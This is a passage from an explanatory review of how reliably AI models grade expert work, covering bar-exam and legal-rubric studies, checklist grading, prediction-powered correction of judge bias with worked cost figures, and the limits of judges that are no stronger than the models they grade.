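Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how well graders agree when the marking rules don't settle the score. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI models marked the same 15 essays, five on each of three questions, using the same official rules and reference answers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything less.

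| | Three examiners | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| **All 15 essays** | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| **Ten essays where the rules settled the mark** | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the models appear far more reliable than the examiners only because of one question, about a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the matter, and the rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha on this question was −0.34.

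Of the 26 models, 22 scored at or near the majority's level and none consistently marked like the third examiner. Choosing a larger or more expensive model made no difference. The models may therefore be useful for predicting the majority's mark, but because they agree with each other, their marks don't show that a candidate's result depends on who marks the essay. With only 15 essays and one dissenting examiner, the study can't show how often this happens, but a simple remedy is for the exam board to set a penalty for the omission and write it into the rules.

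Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, went further by breaking the grading into small questions. They turned Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In an insurance case, for example, whether the company must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external. For each issue, the grader decides whether the answer mentions it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

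Two groups of licensed lawyers marked answers to 44 cases this way, and their alpha was 0.87. Alpha between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models was 0.62 to 0.74. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, it was only 0.20 with the same rubric, so a detailed rubric doesn't make up for a weak judge. Agreement on the reasoning alone may be lower, because half of the total score depends on whether the answer predicts the court's final order, which leaves little to disagree about. When Lee and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the lawyers issue by issue, they found that it tended to score answers too high because it accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the right one.

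Lee and colleagues also had the models give each answer a single mark from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment for reference. The models agreed with each other less than when they marked issue by issue. The paper didn't make the same comparison for the lawyers, so this shows that marking issue by issue makes models more consistent with each other, but not how much closer it brings them to lawyers.

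Checking whether a text contains a particular fact is easier still. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports against 44,102 criteria. A report met a criterion if it covered a specific relationship between two subjects, and each criterion was backed by a passage from Wikipedia. The model's verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.893, where 1 means every verdict matched. But a report could cover every relationship on the list and still contain serious errors elsewhere.

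Graders find it harder to agree when they have to decide for themselves what a good answer needs. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) asked models 615 questions from business school cases, and a Gemini model marked the answers using checklists made from the instructors' solutions. To test the marking, three people with experience of grading at business schools wrote their own checklists before marking answers. The rank correlation between their marks and the model's was 0.54, but this is based on only ten answers that all three marked, and they often disagreed with each other too.

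As in HELM Instruct, averages were much more stable than individual marks. When Patel and colleagues tried three judges, all ranked the tested models in the same overall order but agreed only moderately on single questions.

An evaluator can therefore get closer agreement by asking narrow questions, settling borderline cases in advance and using a strong judge. A list of headings isn't enough. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had a criterion worth 30 points for the use of legal provisions, but it still had to decide what counted as good use. Lee and colleagues' criteria already contain the legal analysis, so the model only has to compare the answer with it.

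### Combining a few expert verdicts with many model verdicts

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between experts and a model. The model can judge everything, the experts can judge a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model is:

estimated expert win rate = model's win rate on all items + average of (expert's verdict − model's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the charity's judge model compares 10,000 pairs of replies and picks model A's reply in 58% of them. The lawyers judge 200 of those pairs and pick A's reply in 51%, while the judge model picks it in 57% of the same 200. The judge model overstates A's share by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the pairs is 58 − 6 = 52%. Unell and colleagues describe a modern version of this correction, called prediction-powered inference, which also gives a valid margin of error.

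The correction removes the model's average bias, but it can add noise. If a verdict scores 1 when it favours A and 0 when it favours B, and the experts and the model each favour A half the time, an expert's verdict has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the two verdicts is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance equals the disagreement rate. GDPval's 66%, treated here as a plain agreement rate, gives a variance of 0.34, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the experts' verdicts alone.

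The evaluator can fix this by giving the model less weight. Multiplying all of its verdicts by a weight w changes the charity's estimate to 51 + w × (58 − 57). A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. In this balanced case, the best weight is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The share of expert verdicts saved is the square of that correlation:

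| Agreement with experts | Correlation | Expert verdicts needed with the full correction | Expert verdicts needed with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No model** | – | 100 | 100 |
| **66%** | 0.32 | 136 | 90 |
| **75%** | 0.50 | 100 | 75 |
| **85%** | 0.70 | 60 | 51 |
| **95%** | 0.90 | 20 | 19 |

At 66% agreement, using the model reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by about 10%. The charity's lawyers cost about $4,700 for 200 pairs, so the charity would save about $480 before paying for the model. At 85% agreement, it would save about half the lawyers' cost, or $2,300.

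These figures assume that the items are independent, that the experts' sample is random and that the evaluator can collect unlimited model verdicts. If the model judges only twice as many items as the experts, the saving at 85% agreement falls from a half to about a quarter. This matters for benchmarks like GDPval, which has only 220 public tasks. A model can cheaply grade thousands of attempts at those tasks, but more attempts aren't a substitute for new tasks.

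The evaluator also needs expert verdicts to measure how often the model agrees with experts. Unell and colleagues reduced the number needed by 32.5% by choosing the items more carefully. Their program draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. The experts then mark only that sample. This works if models disagree with each other on the same kinds of items where they disagree with experts. If the models all make the same mistakes, as they may have on the Thai exam, comparing them with each other won't reveal those mistakes.

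### Grading work beyond the grader's ability

A judge is least helpful when the model it judges is at least as good as it is. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The value of the judge depends on which ten it gets wrong:

| The judge's ten mistakes | Expert verdicts saved |
|---|---|
| **It marks ten right answers wrong** | 44% |
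| **It makes five mistakes of each kind** | 20% |
| **It marks all ten wrong answers right** | 0% |

In the last row the judge approves every answer, so it is right 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. Even in the best case, the judge flags 20 answers, of which only ten are wrong. As long as the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, at most half of its flags can be correct, and the saving can't exceed 50%. Dorner and co-authors showed that this limit, a factor of two, holds more generally. It doesn't restrict the savings in the balanced example, where always choosing the same side would be right only 50% of the time and the judge does much better.

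Human experts face a similar problem, because a model may be right where the expert's answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. Model A answers 960 correctly, including those 50, but scores only 91% because the key marks those 50 as wrong. Model B answers only 930 correctly, including 10 of those 50, but repeats the expert's mistakes on the other 40, so it scores 96% and ranks first. Errors in the key can decide the ranking when models score above 90%, though they hardly matter when models score 50%.

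The business cases may already show signs of this. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%, slightly below the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.4%. Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's training focused on software. But the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than either, and the checklists gave no credit for good points the instructors hadn't made. Both models may have been close to the highest score this judge and these checklists could give. Having business professors compare the two models' answers directly would help settle the question.

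Grading by comparison avoids a fixed ceiling because the baseline can be raised. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval could keep measuring progress by replacing the professional's work with a stronger model's. Graders would still have to tell which of two excellent pieces of work is better, though, and Gonzalez and colleagues concede that even their specialists may have rejected some valid proofs that used an unusual approach.

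AI can help experts to judge, but there is less evidence on this than on how well models judge alone. Alexander cites a randomised study at a 2025 AI conference in which reviewers received AI feedback on their reviews. The reviewers revised about a quarter of these reviews, and readers tended to prefer the revised versions. In Patel and colleagues' test, the graders saw the model's mark after giving their own, and in 74% of cases they preferred the model's mark or thought it equally good. MT-Bench's raters were sometimes willing to change their votes after seeing GPT-4's judgement.

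None of these results shows that the experts became more accurate. A reviewer might accept the AI's point because it is right or because it is well written, and the Polish committee's first impression shows how easily good writing can mislead an expert. A better test would plant known errors in the work and count how many the experts find with and without the AI's help. It should also include sound work that the AI wrongly criticises, to see whether the experts defend it.
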